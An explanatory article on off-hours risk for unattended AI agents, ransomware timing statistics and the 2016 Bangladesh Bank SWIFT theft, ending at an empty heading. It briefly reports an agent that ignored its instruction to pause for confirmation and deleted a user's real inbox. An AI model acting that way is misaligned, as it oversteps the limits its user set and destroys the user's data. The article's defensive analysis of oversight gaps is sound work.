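# Off-hours attacks and failures as a risk for unattended AI agents

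## What off-hours risk means and how to measure it

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that takes actions as well as answering questions. It opens websites, sends email, edits files, runs code and spends money through accounts that its user has connected. Many agents now run continuously, including when the people responsible for them are off work. This creates off-hours risk, the extra danger that something will go wrong, or do more damage, because it happens at night, at a weekend or on a public holiday in the local time of the organisation affected.

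### Agents that work through the night

OpenAI's Dots, personal agents launched in September 2026 for its more expensive plans, are a current example. On 2 December, OpenAI opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month and to users in Europe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). A Dot has its own computer and browser in OpenAI's cloud, so it keeps working when the user closes their laptop. OpenAI promises that a Dot "can work towards your goals 24/7" (quoted in Reynar, 2026, *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*). Between requests, it reads through the user's connected apps to find ways to help.

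*OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes three safeguards on the agent: its background research uses read-only tools, users can write rules that block an action or require approval for it, and sensitive jobs such as changing a password stay with the user. The product page for Anthropic's *Claude Duet*, a rival agent, describes a similar offer. In the page's sample conversation, the agent updates a slide deck at 5:48 a.m. and has drafted refunds for a weekend's 27 wrong deliveries. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes agents that whole teams can share, which prepare reports, write code, answer messages and keep working after the staff have stopped.

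An agent is unattended when it keeps acting while nobody who could stop it is watching or quickly reachable. This depends more on the hour than on the product. A Dot is attended while its owner sits at a desk following its activity, but usually not at 3 a.m. An approval rule helps at that hour because it makes the agent wait if no human answers. This is a fail-safe default, which for an agent means pausing or continuing with narrower permissions.

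The default only works if the agent keeps to it. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) describes how Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, ran agents on a Mac mini using the OpenClaw software and told them to pause and ask for confirmation. This went well for weeks in a test inbox. In the real inbox, the agent lost the instruction and deleted everything, even though Yue was awake and close enough to run to the machine, which she did. The response gap is the time from the start of a harmful event, such as this deletion, to the first action by someone able to stop it.

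### Who is on duty

Organisations have two standard ways to keep the response gap short. One is the security operations centre, or SOC, a team that watches computer systems for signs of attack. According to the NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, software gathers logs from across the organisation, checks them against rules and issues alerts, which analysts then sort through. The team is often separate from the staff who run the systems.

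*SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), an annual survey for the training organisation SANS, gives 10 full-time staff as the usual size of a security operations centre, which works out at two or three people on duty at a time over a 168-hour week. In that survey, 79% of centres operated around the clock, while some others used rotating cover or called people in as needed. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) lists monitoring among the functions that organisations most commonly outsource, often for off-hours cover.

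The other arrangement is an on-call rota, in which staff take turns being reachable at home and software pages whoever is on call when an alert is severe enough. Someone has to decide in advance what counts as severe, and they can get it wrong. The SANS Institute describes a July 2026 intrusion by an autonomous agent in which the monitoring raised alerts, but over a weekend and at the wrong severity, so nobody on call got a page. SANS, which sells training for such cases, now suggests that security teams ask whether anyone would be paged within an hour of an attack beginning at 2 a.m. on a Saturday.

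For agents, the useful measure is coverage, meaning the hours when someone with the knowledge and authority to stop the agent is on duty or reachable within a stated time. A SOC that never closes doesn't guarantee coverage, because its night analyst is looking for intruders. If a sales agent sends customers the wrong prices all night from its own account with valid credentials, the activity may look like ordinary business, and the analyst may not have the authority to switch the agent off anyway. So the 79% figure probably overstates the share of these organisations that could stop a misbehaving agent at 3 a.m.

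### Three claims that need different evidence

The security vendor Abnormal AI writes that most attacks begin at 2 a.m. on a holiday weekend, when few analysts are working, rather than at 9 a.m. on a Tuesday, and adds, "That timing isn't a coincidence; it's a strategy." The passage gives no figures, and few attacks would begin in any particular hour even if they were spread evenly across the 168 hours of the week. It also combines a claim about when attackers choose to act with one about how well defenders respond. Discussions of night and weekend work often add a third claim, about errors. Any of the three could be true even if the other two were false.

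The claim about attackers is that they deliberately choose times when the response will be weak. A high rate of attacks at night is some evidence for this, but it isn't conclusive. If an attacker works nine to five in a city eight hours ahead of the victim, every attack will land between 1 a.m. and 9 a.m. in the victim's time, even though the attacker might never have considered the victim's staffing. Better evidence would be attacks that coincide with the victim's public holidays when the attacker's own country has none, or an intruder who has everything ready on Wednesday but waits until Friday night. Attackers' private messages about timing would be better still. A low overall rate at night wouldn't refute the claim, because some attacks need an employee at a desk to click on something, and including them in the count can hide a smaller group of attackers who do wait for the weekend.

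Whether errors seem more common off-hours depends on what the error count is divided by. For example, a hypothetical payments office might make 900 payments in business hours, 9 of them wrong, and 100 payments off-hours, 3 of them wrong. Only a quarter of the errors happen off-hours, and there are far fewer per hour then, but the error rate per payment is 3% off-hours and 1% in business hours. The rate per payment is the relevant one for judging whether off-hours work is worse, but only if the payments are alike. If the office leaves its odd and urgent cases for the evening, those cases may explain the whole difference.

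Agents don't get tired, so if they make more errors at night, the most plausible reason is that no one is there to correct them between steps. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system 95% accurate on single steps "becomes chaotic over a 20-step autonomous workflow". If the steps are independent and the agent never catches its own mistakes, the chance of a run without errors is 0.95 to the power 20, or 36%. Models have improved since Anadkat spoke in February 2026, but longer runs offset the improvement. Under the same assumptions, an agent that is 99.5% accurate per step has a 37% chance of completing 200 steps without an error. The direct test would be to give the same agent the same tasks with and without a person checking along the way. A comparison of its daytime and nighttime errors would also reflect any other differences between the two periods.

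The remaining claim is that the same event does more harm off-hours, usually because help comes late. Conditions at the time can also matter. An erroneous sale does more damage in a thin market, where there are so few standing orders that a modest trade moves the price sharply, and this damage can occur before anyone could have reacted. To test the claim, a researcher needs events of the same kind that began at different hours, and must know when each began, when someone first acted, and how much damage it did. Accidents make a cleaner test than attacks because nobody chooses when they happen. If attackers save their biggest targets for the weekend, weekend attacks will do more harm even when the response is just as quick.

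Such records are scarce. In the 2026 survey, Crowley found that 70% of respondents reported the number of incidents handled, making it the most widely reported SOC measure, as it had been for ten years running. Crowley objects that this count shows little beyond how busy a centre is, and prefers measures such as the time from detection to containment. That would be an improvement, but it differs from the response gap because it starts at detection. If an attack ran unseen from Friday to Monday, and staff detected it when they arrived and contained it an hour later, the recorded time would be one hour.

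### Why the off-hours share misleads

The most common statistic in this field, and the one ransomware reports tend to lead with, is the off-hours share, the percentage of all events that fall outside business hours. It sounds more alarming than it should because a 40-hour business week takes up only 24% of the 168 hours in a week. If events arrive at random, 76% of them will fall off-hours, or 77% with ten public holidays a year. A report that three quarters of attacks happen outside working hours is therefore consistent with attackers choosing their times at random.

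The rate ratio corrects for this. It is the number of events per off-hour divided by the number per business hour. Let s be the off-hours share, written as a fraction, and h the business hours in a week. Out of N events in a typical week, sN fall in the 168 − h off-hours and (1 − s)N fall in the h business hours. Dividing one rate by the other cancels N and leaves

R = [s/(1 − s)] × [h/(168 − h)]

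An R of 1 means events are as frequent in off-hours as in business hours, and an R below 1 means they are less frequent in off-hours. With a 40-hour working week, the second bracket is 40/128, or 0.31. An off-hours share of 60% then gives an R of 0.47, so an off-hour has less than half as many events as a business hour, though most readers would take that share as a sign that attackers prefer the night. A share of 90% gives an R of 2.8.

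Measurements of off-hours risk depend heavily on what counts as business hours, and not all publishers of these figures use the same definition.

| Off-hours share | R, 40-hour week | R, 50-hour week | R, 60-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 60% | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| 76% | 0.99 | 1.34 | 1.76 |
| 85% | 1.77 | 2.40 | 3.15 |
| 90% | 2.81 | 3.81 | 5.00 |

An off-hours share of 76% is no excess if the office keeps a 40-hour week, but it is a sizeable one if business hours run from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. Readers can't convert a share into a rate without knowing how business hours were defined.

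Small samples can also mislead. If 17 of 20 incidents fall off-hours, the share is 85% and R is 1.77, but random timing would produce 17 or more about one time in four. The off-hours share also depends on which moment is recorded. Staff who find on Monday morning that money left the account on Saturday night may log a Monday incident, which lowers the share. If an intruder gets in on a Tuesday afternoon and does the visible damage on Saturday, a log that shows only the damage raises it.

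### How long an event waits

The rate ratio measures how often events happen, but not how long they last. To estimate duration, suppose a team works from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., Monday to Friday, has nobody on call, and spots any problem as soon as someone is in the office. The week has five gaps: four weekday nights of 16 hours each, and one weekend of 64 hours, from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday.

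An event that falls at a random moment in a gap of g hours waits g/2 hours on average. The chance that it falls in that gap in the first place is g/168. Multiplying the two gives g²/2 divided by 168, and adding up the five gaps gives the average wait for an event at a random moment of the week:

(4 × 16²/2 + 64²/2) / 168 = 2,560/168 = 15.2 hours

This average includes events in business hours, which have no wait. The average for off-hours events alone is 20 hours. The total waiting in a gap grows with the square of the gap's length, so the weekend accounts for 80% of all waiting although it takes up only 38% of the week.

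An attacker can choose when to strike. Striking just after closing on a Friday gives them 64 hours before work resumes, about four times the average for a random moment, or 88 hours if Monday is a holiday. Striking just after closing on a Tuesday gives them 16 hours, which is barely above that average. In this model, nearly all the advantage of choosing the time comes from picking a weekend rather than a weeknight.

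The timing of attacks can matter a great deal even if neither their number nor the rate ratio changes. Suppose attacks are spread evenly through the week, so that 76% fall off-hours and R is 1. If the attackers then move all of their off-hours attacks to just after 5 p.m. on Friday, R is still 1, because the formula lumps all 128 off-hours together, but the average wait rises from 15 hours to 49. Only data broken down by day and hour would show the shift.

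How much a delay matters depends on the kind of harm. Some harm is done within minutes, as with Yue's inbox, and then it makes no difference whether help arrives after 16 hours or 64. Other harm grows for as long as the process runs. Irrevocable actions, such as a settled payment or a deletion without backup, fall in between because nobody can undo them after a short recall period. For these, the response gap matters mainly if it is longer than the recall period. If that period is 24 hours, the 9-to-5 team will always be back in time after a weekday night, but it will be too late for anything that happens between 5 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Sunday. That window covers 24% of events that happen at random times and all the attacks timed for Friday evening.

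An on-call engineer changes these numbers more than anything else in the model. If someone always acts within an hour, the Friday attacker gets one hour instead of 64 and has little reason to prefer Friday. But if one page in ten goes unanswered until Monday morning, the Friday attacker gets 7.3 hours on average, and 6.4 of those come from the unanswered pages.

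## Ransomware at night, at weekends and on holidays

Ransomware is software that encrypts an organisation's files so that nobody can open them without a key, which the attackers offer to sell. It is the best-documented case for testing whether attackers choose when to attack, because encryption usually leaves a clear time stamp and many victims call in outside investigators, some of whom publish statistics on their cases.

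### Why attackers can choose the moment of encryption

Encryption comes at the end of a longer break-in. *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages, based on cases handled in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. Intruders get in, for example, by exploiting a flaw in a firewall or remote-access gateway or by logging in with a stolen password. They install a way back in, obtain an administrator's credentials, map the network and move from machine to machine. In 77% of the intrusions they also stole data, or probably did, so that they could threaten to publish it. Finally they disable security software, delete backups and run the encryption program, often on many machines at once through a script or scheduled task.

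The timing of the early steps depends partly on the victim, since a phishing email works only when an employee opens it. By the last step, encryption, the attackers control much of the network and can run the ransomware immediately or schedule it for Saturday night. Timing also matters more to them at this step, because encryption is hard to miss and staff who see it begin can still disconnect machines.

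Most ransomware crews have some time to choose when to start encrypting. *Ransomware Rebounds* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2024) reports a median of six days between first access and encryption in Mandiant's 2023 cases, with a range from zero to 116. Almost a third of the attacks reached encryption within 48 hours. A few took less than five minutes, which suggests that a program was attacking every vulnerable machine it could find and nobody was choosing the hour for a particular victim.

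*Nowhere, man* (2026), the security company Sophos' yearly analysis of its own cases, reports that intruders took a median of 3.4 hours to go after Active Directory, the Windows system that controls accounts and permissions across a network. Anyone who controls it can push a program to most of the organisation's computers. Data theft comes about 79 hours into the attack. Some crews could therefore probably encrypt files a day or two earlier than they do.

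### What incident responders have recorded

In 2020, Mandiant, then part of FireEye, examined dozens of ransomware cases from 2017 to 2019 and found that attackers started the encryption outside working hours in 76% of them. Security companies still repeat this figure. SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Is Mostly Deployed After Hours* reports that Mandiant used the victim's time zone and working week, and counted weekends and anything between 6 p.m. and 8 a.m. on a weekday as after hours. That leaves 50 working hours a week, so 70% of attacks would fall outside them if the timing were random. At 76%, attacks were 1.3 times as frequent per hour outside working hours as during them.

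Sophos also uses the victim's local time and counts 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., Monday to Friday, as business hours, but it finds a larger excess of off-hours attacks. Its 2026 report covers 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025 in 70 countries and territories, and 84% of them involved organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. Attackers launched 88.10% of the ransomware off-hours, so the hourly rate was 3.1 times the rate during business hours.

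Sophos doesn't state how many attacks the 88.10% figure is based on. It says the figure comes from "the entire dataset", which could mean the year's cases or all cases since 2020. The all-time share a year earlier was also 88%, so either reading is possible. The smallest sample that can produce 88.10% is 42 attacks, 37 of them off-hours, and random timing would give a result that lopsided less than one time in a hundred. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, whichever dataset Sophos meant.

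Sophos' two earlier figures also put most ransomware attacks outside working hours. *It takes two* (2025) gives 83% for 2024. Shier (2023), in *Time keeps on slippin’ slippin’ slippin’*, found that only 5 of 53 ransomware attacks in the first half of 2023 took place between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. on a weekday, and three of those were before 9 a.m.

| Source | Period | Ransomware sample | Off-hours share | R, 50-hour week | R, 40-hour week |
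|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecurityWeek, on Mandiant | 2017–2019 | Dozens of cases | 76% | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Shier | January–June 2023 | 53 attacks | 91% | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Sadayappan and colleagues | 2023 | Not stated | 75–76% | 1.3 | 0.9–1.0 |
| Sophos | 2024 | Part of 413 cases | 83% | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Sophos | November 2024–October 2025 | Part of 661 cases | 88% | 3.1 | 2.3 |

The last column applies only to shares calculated with a 40-hour week. Mandiant in 2020 and Sophos in 2023 and 2026 used 50 hours, so the second-to-last column applies to them. Recounting the attacks with a shorter working day would change the share as well as the ratio. If Shier had counted the working day from 9 a.m., three of the five daytime attacks would have been off-hours.

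When the share is already high, a small increase raises the ratio a lot, so Sophos' rise from 83% to 88% may only reflect a change in the mix of cases. The gap between the two companies is harder to dismiss. It might exist because Sophos has many small clients, whose offices are more likely to be empty at night, but neither company has tested this.

Headlines based on these shares tend to mislead because most of the week falls outside business hours. Darktrace's *I'm sorry, we're closed*, a security vendor's blog post, cites the 76% figure alongside an argument that attackers exploit the slower response of absent staff. If attacks fell at random, about 30 in every 100 would come during the week's 50 business hours. Mandiant's 2020 study found 24, only six fewer, and the latest Sophos figures show 12, which is 18 fewer. If some attackers avoid the victim's working day and the rest strike at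 random, the avoiders would be about a fifth of the attackers in Mandiant's study and 60% of those in Sophos' figures. Those shares are substantial, particularly the second, but well below the 76% and 88% of attacks that came outside business hours.

Versions of Sophos' announcement disagree with its full report on the share of data theft that happens off-hours. Al Bawaba's *Sophos Active Adversary Report 2026* (2026) gives 65%, while the full report, which is the better authority, gives 78.85%. If the share were 65%, theft would be less common per hour off-hours than during the working day, at 0.8 times the rate, but at 78.85% it is 1.6 times as common.

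### Nights more than weekends

Dark Reading's *Many Ransomware Attacks Can be Stopped Before They Begin* reports that 27% of the ransomware attacks in Mandiant's 2020 study came at a weekend, slightly less than the 28.6% expected if attacks were spread evenly across the week. Another 49% came on weekdays before 8 a.m. or after 6 p.m. Per hour, attacks were about 1.5 times as common on weekday nights as in business hours, and 1.2 times as common at weekends.

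The latest Sophos data show a similar pattern. Off-hours encryption was spread almost evenly across the seven days, with a slight bump on Thursdays and Fridays. Because a Saturday has 24 off-hours and a Tuesday only 14, an even spread across days means a higher hourly rate on weekday nights than at weekends. If the spread were perfectly even, the hourly rate would be about 3.8 times the business-hours rate on weekday nights and 2.2 times at weekends.

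Other counts show more attacks towards the end of the week. The risk-rating company RiskRecon analysed 650 publicly reported attacks, and Security Boulevard's *Ransomware Actors Attack Most Often on Fridays* (2021) gives Friday's share as 19%, compared with a daily average of 14%. But Wednesday came next with 17%, and Sunday had 15%. Shier found that 43% of ransomware attacks in early 2023 fell on a Friday or Saturday, but had only medium confidence in this because some victims may have discovered the attack earlier in the week and called Sophos later. In its 2024 cases, Sophos no longer saw a preference for any day.

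This is odd if attackers want the longest possible delay before anyone responds, since they would get that by striking on a Friday evening. The most likely explanation is that waiting risks detection. A crew that becomes ready at a random moment between Monday morning and Friday evening would wait 53 hours on average for the weekend, and the median attack in Sophos' latest cases was detected after only three days. Waiting until the end of the business day takes five hours on average if the crew is ready during business hours, and no time otherwise.

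Sophos' timeline also suggests that few attackers steal files on a Wednesday and wait until Friday to encrypt them, because data theft typically preceded detection by just 1.87 hours. Weeknights matter more to defenders than the talk of holiday weekends implies, since extra cover only at weekends would miss about two thirds of the off-hours attacks in either company's data.

### What victims report

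The weekend effect is much stronger in surveys. In the *Ransomware Holiday Risk Report* (2025) by Semperis, a company that sells protection for login systems, 52% of respondents who had been targeted said the attack came on a weekend or holiday. With ten public holidays a year, weekends and holidays make up 31% of days, so the daily attack rate on them would be 2.4 times the rate on working days.

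There are reasons to discount the 52% figure. Semperis had reported 86% in its 2024 edition, and it's hard to believe that attackers changed their habits so much in a year when incident responders saw no comparable shift. Repeat attacks could also inflate the figure. If an organisation is attacked twice at random times, there is a 53% chance that at least one attack falls on a weekend or holiday. So if many respondents had been attacked twice and answered yes for either attack, chance alone would produce a figure of about 52%. People may also remember attacks on holidays better than attacks on ordinary weekdays.

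Respondents should know more about their own staffing than about attackers' schedules. Semperis (2025) reports that, across ten countries, 78% of companies cut the staff of their security operations centre by at least half at weekends and on holidays. SecurityBrief US adds that 6% had no security operations cover outside business hours. Asked why they cut back, 62% cited their staff's work-life balance and 47% cited the business being closed. This is compatible with the SANS finding that 79% of centres run around the clock, because a centre can stay open with half its analysts.

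An older survey of more than 1,200 security professionals, conducted for the security company Cybereason, found similar cuts. According to BetaNews' *Companies caught off guard by holiday and weekend ransomware attacks*, 44% of companies cut security staffing by as much as 70% on weekends and holidays, and 21% by as much as 90%. More than a third of those attacked on a weekend or holiday thought the timing had increased their financial losses, although they could only guess what the same attack would have cost on a weekday.

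So organisations do respond more weakly outside working hours, and attackers can expect this without inside information, but that doesn't show that they time their attacks to exploit it.

### The attackers' own clocks

Time zones might also explain the night-time excess. A crew working from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. in Moscow is active from 1 a.m. to 10 a.m. New York time in winter, and an hour later in summer, so 67–78% of its shift falls outside New York's business hours. The whole shift falls outside business hours in Los Angeles. The time difference alone could therefore produce a figure close to Mandiant's 76% in a mostly American sample. In London, however, the same shift covers most of the working day.

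The hours in Sophos' data don't fit this explanation well. Sophos could establish the start time of 321 attacks of several kinds between January 2023 and October 2025. In the victims' local time, 37% began between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with the 17% expected if timing were random, and the four quietest hours all fell between 6 a.m. and noon. The Moscow crew would be at work during much of New York's quiet period. To attack London between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m. in winter, it would have to work from 2 a.m. to 6 a.m. A peak in the middle of the night across many countries looks more like attackers choosing their hours by the victim's clock, although some criminals keep odd hours and they don't all live in one city.

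Separate figures for each region would be a better test. If European victims alone showed the same peak, the time-zone explanation would be very weak. Investigators may also be able to check attackers' clocks directly, because Windows remote-desktop logs can show the connecting computer's offset from UTC, according to Sophos's 2025 report. Attackers who hand the work to AI agents would have no regular working hours to detect.

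Some evidence on when ransomware groups work comes from the sites where they name their victims. The research group Ransomnews studied 16,699 listings that 200 groups posted on these sites between May 2024 and May 2026. Positive Technologies' *Ransomware operators' workday* reports that half the listings appeared between 6 p.m. and 1 a.m. Moscow time, which is the working day on the US East Coast, and only 16% appeared at weekends. Security Affairs' *Ransomware Operators Keep Business Hours. The Data Proves It* concludes that defenders should stop planning around hackers who work at 3 a.m.

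That conclusion doesn't follow, because listings don't show when attacks happened. Sadayappan and colleagues explain in their 2026 analysis that groups typically list only victims who have refused to negotiate or to complete a deal, so the post comes after the encryption. The person posting may not be the one who broke in, and may time the post for American readers. But the weekly rhythm of listings could still matter. If the people who encrypt also work less at weekends, they should carry out far less than 28.6% of their attacks then, and Mandiant's 27% would be a sign that some of them do choose weekends.

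The best evidence for deliberate timing in these records is the difference between data theft and encryption. If time zones explained the night-time excess, the ratio should be about the same for both, but it is 1.6 for theft and 3.1 for encryption. Attackers seem to prefer the night for encryption in particular, and the obvious possible reason is that no staff are there to interrupt it. The comparison isn't clean, because the theft figure may include crews that never intended to encrypt anything.

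### Attacks that daytime staff stop

Attackers might also try just as often by day but fail more often, and failed attempts can be missing from ransomware statistics. In its 2025 report, Sophos explains that quick detection often cuts a ransomware attack short, and the case is then counted as a network breach. Ransomware made up 65% of the 2024 cases in which organisations without Sophos' monitoring service called for help, but only 29% of cases among customers with the service.

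If attempts were spread evenly through the week, daytime staff would need to stop about a quarter of the attacks that would have reached encryption at night to produce Mandiant's rate ratio of 1.3, which is easy to believe. To produce Sophos' 3.1, they would need to stop 68%, which seems high when more than half of the organisations in the sample have 250 employees or fewer. Failed daytime attacks probably account for some of the off-hours excess in Sophos' data and could account for all of it in Mandiant's.

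Where this explanation is right, off-hours attacks are more dangerous because nobody is there to interrupt them, even if the attackers didn't plan the timing.

Both companies also draw their cases only from customers and from victims who asked for help. An organisation that catches an attack at 11 a.m. and deals with it internally is not counted. Both companies sell response services, so they have a commercial interest in people believing that attackers strike when the customer's own staff are away.

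Many ransomware crews probably wait to encrypt until the victim's staff have gone home. The 60% implied by Sophos' figures is best read as an upper estimate, because time zones and failed daytime attempts must explain part of the excess. There is much less evidence that crews wait for the weekend.

### Holiday attacks and evidence of intent

On 31 August 2021, shortly before the US Labor Day weekend, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI jointly issued an official warning, *Ransomware Awareness for Holidays and Weekends* (2021). It is more cautious than much of what vendors have written since. The agencies wrote that criminals "may view" holiday weekends as attractive, but said they had no specific information about an attack on the coming one. They described three attacks without naming the victims, whom Vumetric's *FBI, CISA* (2021) identifies as Colonial Pipeline, JBS and Kaseya.

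- **Colonial Pipeline, May 2021.** Attackers using the DarkSide ransomware encrypted the energy company's office network just before the Mother's Day weekend, and it suspended operations for a week. Mother's Day is always a Sunday and gives nobody an extra day off, so this was an ordinary weekend as far as staffing went. That the attackers chose it is an inference, and a weak one.
- **JBS, May 2021.** The REvil gang attacked the meat producer over the Memorial Day weekend and halted production at plants in the United States and Australia. JBS paid $11 million. The long weekend fits deliberate timing, but again the choice is inferred from the date.
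- **Kaseya, July 2021.** Over the Fourth of July weekend, REvil attacked the company's software for managing other firms' computers, and the damage reached up to 1,500 businesses. The same gang had now struck on two American long weekends in about five weeks, which is more suggestive than either date alone. The choice is still inferred.

Three cases are too few to show that holidays are more dangerous. The FBI received 2,084 ransomware complaints between January and July 2021. The three weekends, including the two Monday holidays, cover 8 of the 212 days in that period, so about 79 complaints would have fallen on them even if attacks came at random. But the agencies were writing about unusually damaging attacks, and gangs may well wait for long weekends to attack their largest victims. Testing that would require a list of the year's largest attacks, compiled without looking at the dates first.

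Fortune's *Why company hacks tend to happen over holiday weekends* (2021) reports that Bryan Hornung, who runs an IT services company, correctly warned the week before that there would probably be an attack over the Fourth of July. A prediction is stronger evidence than an explanation after the fact, though anyone who gives this warning before every holiday will sometimes be right. Demi Ben-Ari, co-founder of a security company, told Fortune that victims may pay faster because they don't want to lose a whole weekend's business while the ransom rises. That would make holidays attractive to attackers even if security teams were fully staffed.

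Attackers' chats, the instructions that gangs give to affiliates (the crews who use a gang's software for a share of the ransom) and court testimony could show whether attackers plan around the victim's calendar. Leaked chats sometimes record how criminals pick their targets. In messages from April and May 2024 that Sadayappan and colleagues cite in their 2026 analysis, a member of the Basta gang suggests that attacking smaller companies would be more effective, but this concerns the victim's size rather than the timing of the attack.

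In 2020, Mandiant's researchers wrote that some attackers "possibly intentionally" waited for nights, weekends or holidays, a judgement based only on the pattern of attacks. They also found attackers who did not wait for a particular time. ITPro's *Ransomware attacks most likely to strike after-hours* describes incidents in 2019, at retail and professional services firms, in which attackers set encryption to start when a user took a certain action. If that action was an ordinary office task, encryption would most likely have started while people were at work.

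Darktrace's account of an attack on one of its clients comes closer to showing that attackers chose a holiday. The encryption began in the early hours of Christmas Day, more than a week after the intruders had gained a foothold on a desktop computer. That delay is close to the six-day median in Mandiant's 2023 cases, so they could have taken as long without planning around the holiday. To show that they waited, investigators would need to establish when the intruders could first have encrypted the network.

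## Payment fraud timed to closed offices and recall deadlines

Ransomware crews benefit from an empty office because nobody is there to interrupt the encryption. Thieves who steal by bank transfer need a bank to be open to send the money, but they want the office that could ask for it back and the office that would have to return it to be closed.

### How banks send a wire and call it back

Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, keeps most of its dollars at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. To pay someone in Manila, it sends an order over SWIFT, a network that links more than 11,000 financial institutions and carries payment instructions but no money. The New York Fed checks the order's format and credentials, debits the account, and sends the dollars over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments, to a commercial bank where the Manila bank has an account. The commercial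 bank passes the dollars on to the Manila bank, which credits its customer. The whole transfer can happen within a day.

Bangladesh Bank can cancel the order until the New York Fed acts on it. After that, US wire-transfer law generally requires the agreement of the bank that accepted the order. A completed Fedwire payment is final, so the sender can only ask each bank along the chain to return the money. That works if the money is still in the thief's account and the last bank is willing to freeze it, so the practical deadline for a recall is when the thief empties the account.

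Fedwire closes from Friday evening to Sunday evening, New York time, so nobody can send a wire on a Saturday. SWIFT still delivers messages then, but a recall request may sit unread until someone comes in. A thief therefore gets the longest head start by sending the wire just before the weekend.

### The Bangladesh Bank theft of February 2016

The hackers got into Bangladesh Bank's network through a fake job application about a year before the theft. In May 2015, accomplices opened dollar accounts under false names at a Manila branch of Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC), put $500 in each and left them idle for almost nine months. Many of the details about events at RCBC come from Bangladesh Bank's *Complaint* (2019) in its lawsuit against RCBC, so they are one side's allegations. RCBC calls itself a victim of a crime that began in Bangladesh, according to Business Standard.

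Bangladesh's weekend is Friday and Saturday, and New York's is Saturday and Sunday. Monday 8 February was also a Lunar New Year holiday in Manila.

| Dhaka | New York | Manila | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thu 8:36 p.m. | Thu 9:36 a.m. | Thu 10:36 p.m. | Hackers log in to Bangladesh Bank's SWIFT system |
| Thu 11:26 p.m. to Fri 12:02 a.m. | Thu 12:26 to 1:02 p.m. | Fri 1:26 to 2:02 a.m. | New York Fed pays four orders to RCBC accounts, $81.0 million in all |
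| Fri, about 4 a.m. | Thu, about 5 p.m. | Fri, about 6 a.m. | New York Fed queries 12 orders; nobody in Dhaka sees the message |
| Fri 5:30 p.m. | Fri 6:30 a.m. | Fri 7:30 p.m. | RCBC lifts a hold it had just placed on the accounts |
| Sat 12:30 p.m. | Sat 1:30 a.m. | Sat 2:30 p.m. | Dhaka staff print the queries and discover the theft |
| Sat 1:31 p.m. | Sat 2:31 a.m. | Sat 3:31 p.m. | Bangladesh Bank e-mails New York to stop all payments |
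| Mon 5:05 p.m. | Mon 6:05 a.m. | Mon 7:05 p.m. | Bangladesh Bank sends stop requests to RCBC, which is closed |
| Mon 6:30 p.m. | Mon 7:30 a.m. | Mon 8:30 p.m. | New York Fed staff arrive for work |
| Tue 7:11 a.m. | Mon 8:11 p.m. | Tue 9:11 a.m. | RCBC logs back on to SWIFT and finds the stop requests |
| Tue 8:24 to 9:37 a.m. | Mon 9:24 to 10:37 p.m. | Tue 10:24 to 11:37 a.m. | The last $58.2 million leaves the accounts |

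Das and Spicer of Reuters report 35 orders totaling $951 million, while the complaint lists 36. The New York Fed at first rejected most of them because they didn't name an intermediary bank, and the hackers corrected and resent them. The Fed then paid five, worth $101 million. A Sri Lankan bank returned $20 million after noticing that the order misspelled "Foundation". Luck helped stop the rest. The RCBC branch was on Jupiter Street, and Fed staff looked more closely because Jupiter was also the name of a tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions.

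Requests went unread in all three cities. The New York Fed sent its first query on Thursday and two more on Friday, but the hackers had disabled the printer in Dhaka that normally printed incoming messages. On Saturday, Bangladesh Bank e-mailed the Fed at 1:31, 4:44 and 6:03 p.m., according to The Daily Star, and also tried fax and telephone. Das and Spicer report that the Fed monitored that e-mail address and those numbers only on weekdays. When its staff came in on Monday, 91 hours had passed since the first payment to Manila.

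Bangladesh Bank had a joint director on duty, who arrived at about 10:30 on Friday morning, found the printer broken, assumed it was an ordinary fault and left 45 minutes later. By then it was early afternoon in Manila, RCBC was open, and the whole $81.0 million was still in the four accounts. The first large withdrawal, of $22.7 million, came at 3:13 p.m. A phone call to RCBC before then could have saved the full amount if RCBC had acted on it. Having the joint director on duty didn't provide useful coverage, because the director didn't know there was anything to stop.

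Closed offices also explain less of the final loss than most accounts of the theft suggest. According to the complaint, RCBC staff became suspicious on Friday evening and put a hold on the accounts, but a senior manager ordered it lifted within about 45 minutes. When RCBC read the stop requests on Tuesday, 72% of the money ($58.2 million) was still there, because the holiday that delayed the recall had also kept the thieves from withdrawing it. That money left the accounts over the next two and a half hours. If the allegations are right, its loss depended at least as much on people at RCBC ignoring the warnings as on the timing of the theft.

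There is strong evidence that the hackers chose a Thursday evening deliberately. The timing gave them a full business day in New York while Dhaka was closed or closing. In *The Lazarus heist*, White and Lee quote Rakesh Asthana, a security consultant called in by Bangladesh Bank: "The date of Thursday night has a very defined purpose."

It is less clear whether the hackers planned around the holiday in Manila. According to the complaint, they moved towards the SWIFT system on 29 January. The first Thursday available to them was then 4 February, so the Lunar New Year could have helped them by chance. But Das and Spicer report test logins from 24 January. In that case the hackers let one Thursday pass, which fits a plan built around the holiday.

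The New York Fed later set up a 24-hour hotline for its account holders, a source told Das and Spicer. A Bengali news report from 25 November puts the stolen money still unrecovered at $66.4 million (bdnews24.com, 2026). That day, a Dhaka court postponed the deadline for the police report on the theft for the hundredth time.

### E-mail fraud and the value of speed

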